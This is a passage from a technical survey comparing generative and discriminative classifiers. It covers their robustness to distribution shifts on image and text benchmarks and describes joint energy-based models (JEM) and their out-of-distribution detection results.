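Both generative classifiers easily beat the transformer on CelebA and FMoW, but the diffusion classifier has almost no advantage over it on Camelyon. Li, Kumar and Pathak had already found that a larger diffusion model did much worse on Camelyon, which suggests overfitting. The ResNet figures come from separate experiments, so small differences mean little, but the ResNets match the best generative results on two of the three benchmarks. Much of the generative classifiers' apparent advantage in the retest may therefore come from transformers that learned poorly from small datasets.

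On ImageNet, Sudakov and colleagues compared RandAR with a DINOv2 model trained on the same images:

| Test images | RandAR | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 81.3% | 82.7% |
| Artistic renditions | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| Sketches | 45.9% | 35.4% |
| Added Gaussian noise | 65.2% | 50.0% |
| JPEG compression | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 23.3% | 34.5% |

This is a strong result for a generative classifier, although the usual DINOv2 learned from far more images.

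Other shifts favour discriminative models. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to gradually add snow to pictures or make them more like cartoons. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points for a diffusion classifier, 7 for an ordinary vision transformer and 5 for a masked autoencoder adapted to classification. In text, Kasa and colleagues removed random words until performance fell by 10%. The twelve-layer autoregressive classifier reached that point with 38% of the words missing, the discriminative one with 51% and the diffusion one with 54%. Robustness therefore depends on the kind of generative model and the kind of shift.

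### One network for both tasks

A hybrid can keep a classifier's speed and still learn about the inputs. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, treat each logit f_y(x) as log p(x, y), up to a constant that nobody can compute, which makes the energy score −log p(x) up to the same constant. Their joint energy-based model (JEM) also trains the overall level of the logits, which ordinary training leaves free, by maximising

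log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

The first term is the usual classification loss. For the second, the network generates images by starting from noise or earlier samples and taking 20 noisy steps towards lower energy. Training then lowers the energy of real images and raises that of the generated ones. JEM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.9%, compared with 95.8% for a standard classifier. Its detection results, now mainly of historical interest, were these AUROCs:

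| Model and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, likelihood | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| JEM, likelihood | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM, MSP | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Standard classifier, MSP | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

JEM assigned lower likelihood to house numbers than to images like those it was trained on, whereas Glow did the opposite. But JEM's MSP was better than its likelihood at detecting unfamiliar inputs on all three sets. JEM was also more robust to adversarial examples than a standard classifier, especially after a few sampling steps had moved the altered image towards lower energy.

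The main obstacle for joint energy-based models (JEMs) was training, which Grathwohl and colleagues report regularly diverged and had to be restarted with different settings. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) describes later attempts to avoid the sampling or constrain the network. Researchers still use JEMs as generative classifiers, for example in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026). *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (2026) still tests samplers on CIFAR-10.

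Newer hybrids do work on ImageNet. Sudakov and colleagues list 76.4% accuracy for the recent joint energy-based model DAT and 80.3% for an ordinary vision transformer. DAT also scored lower on artistic renditions (37.9% versus 40.9%) and on photographs chosen to fool classifiers (3.4% versus 16.6%), although the two networks have different architectures.
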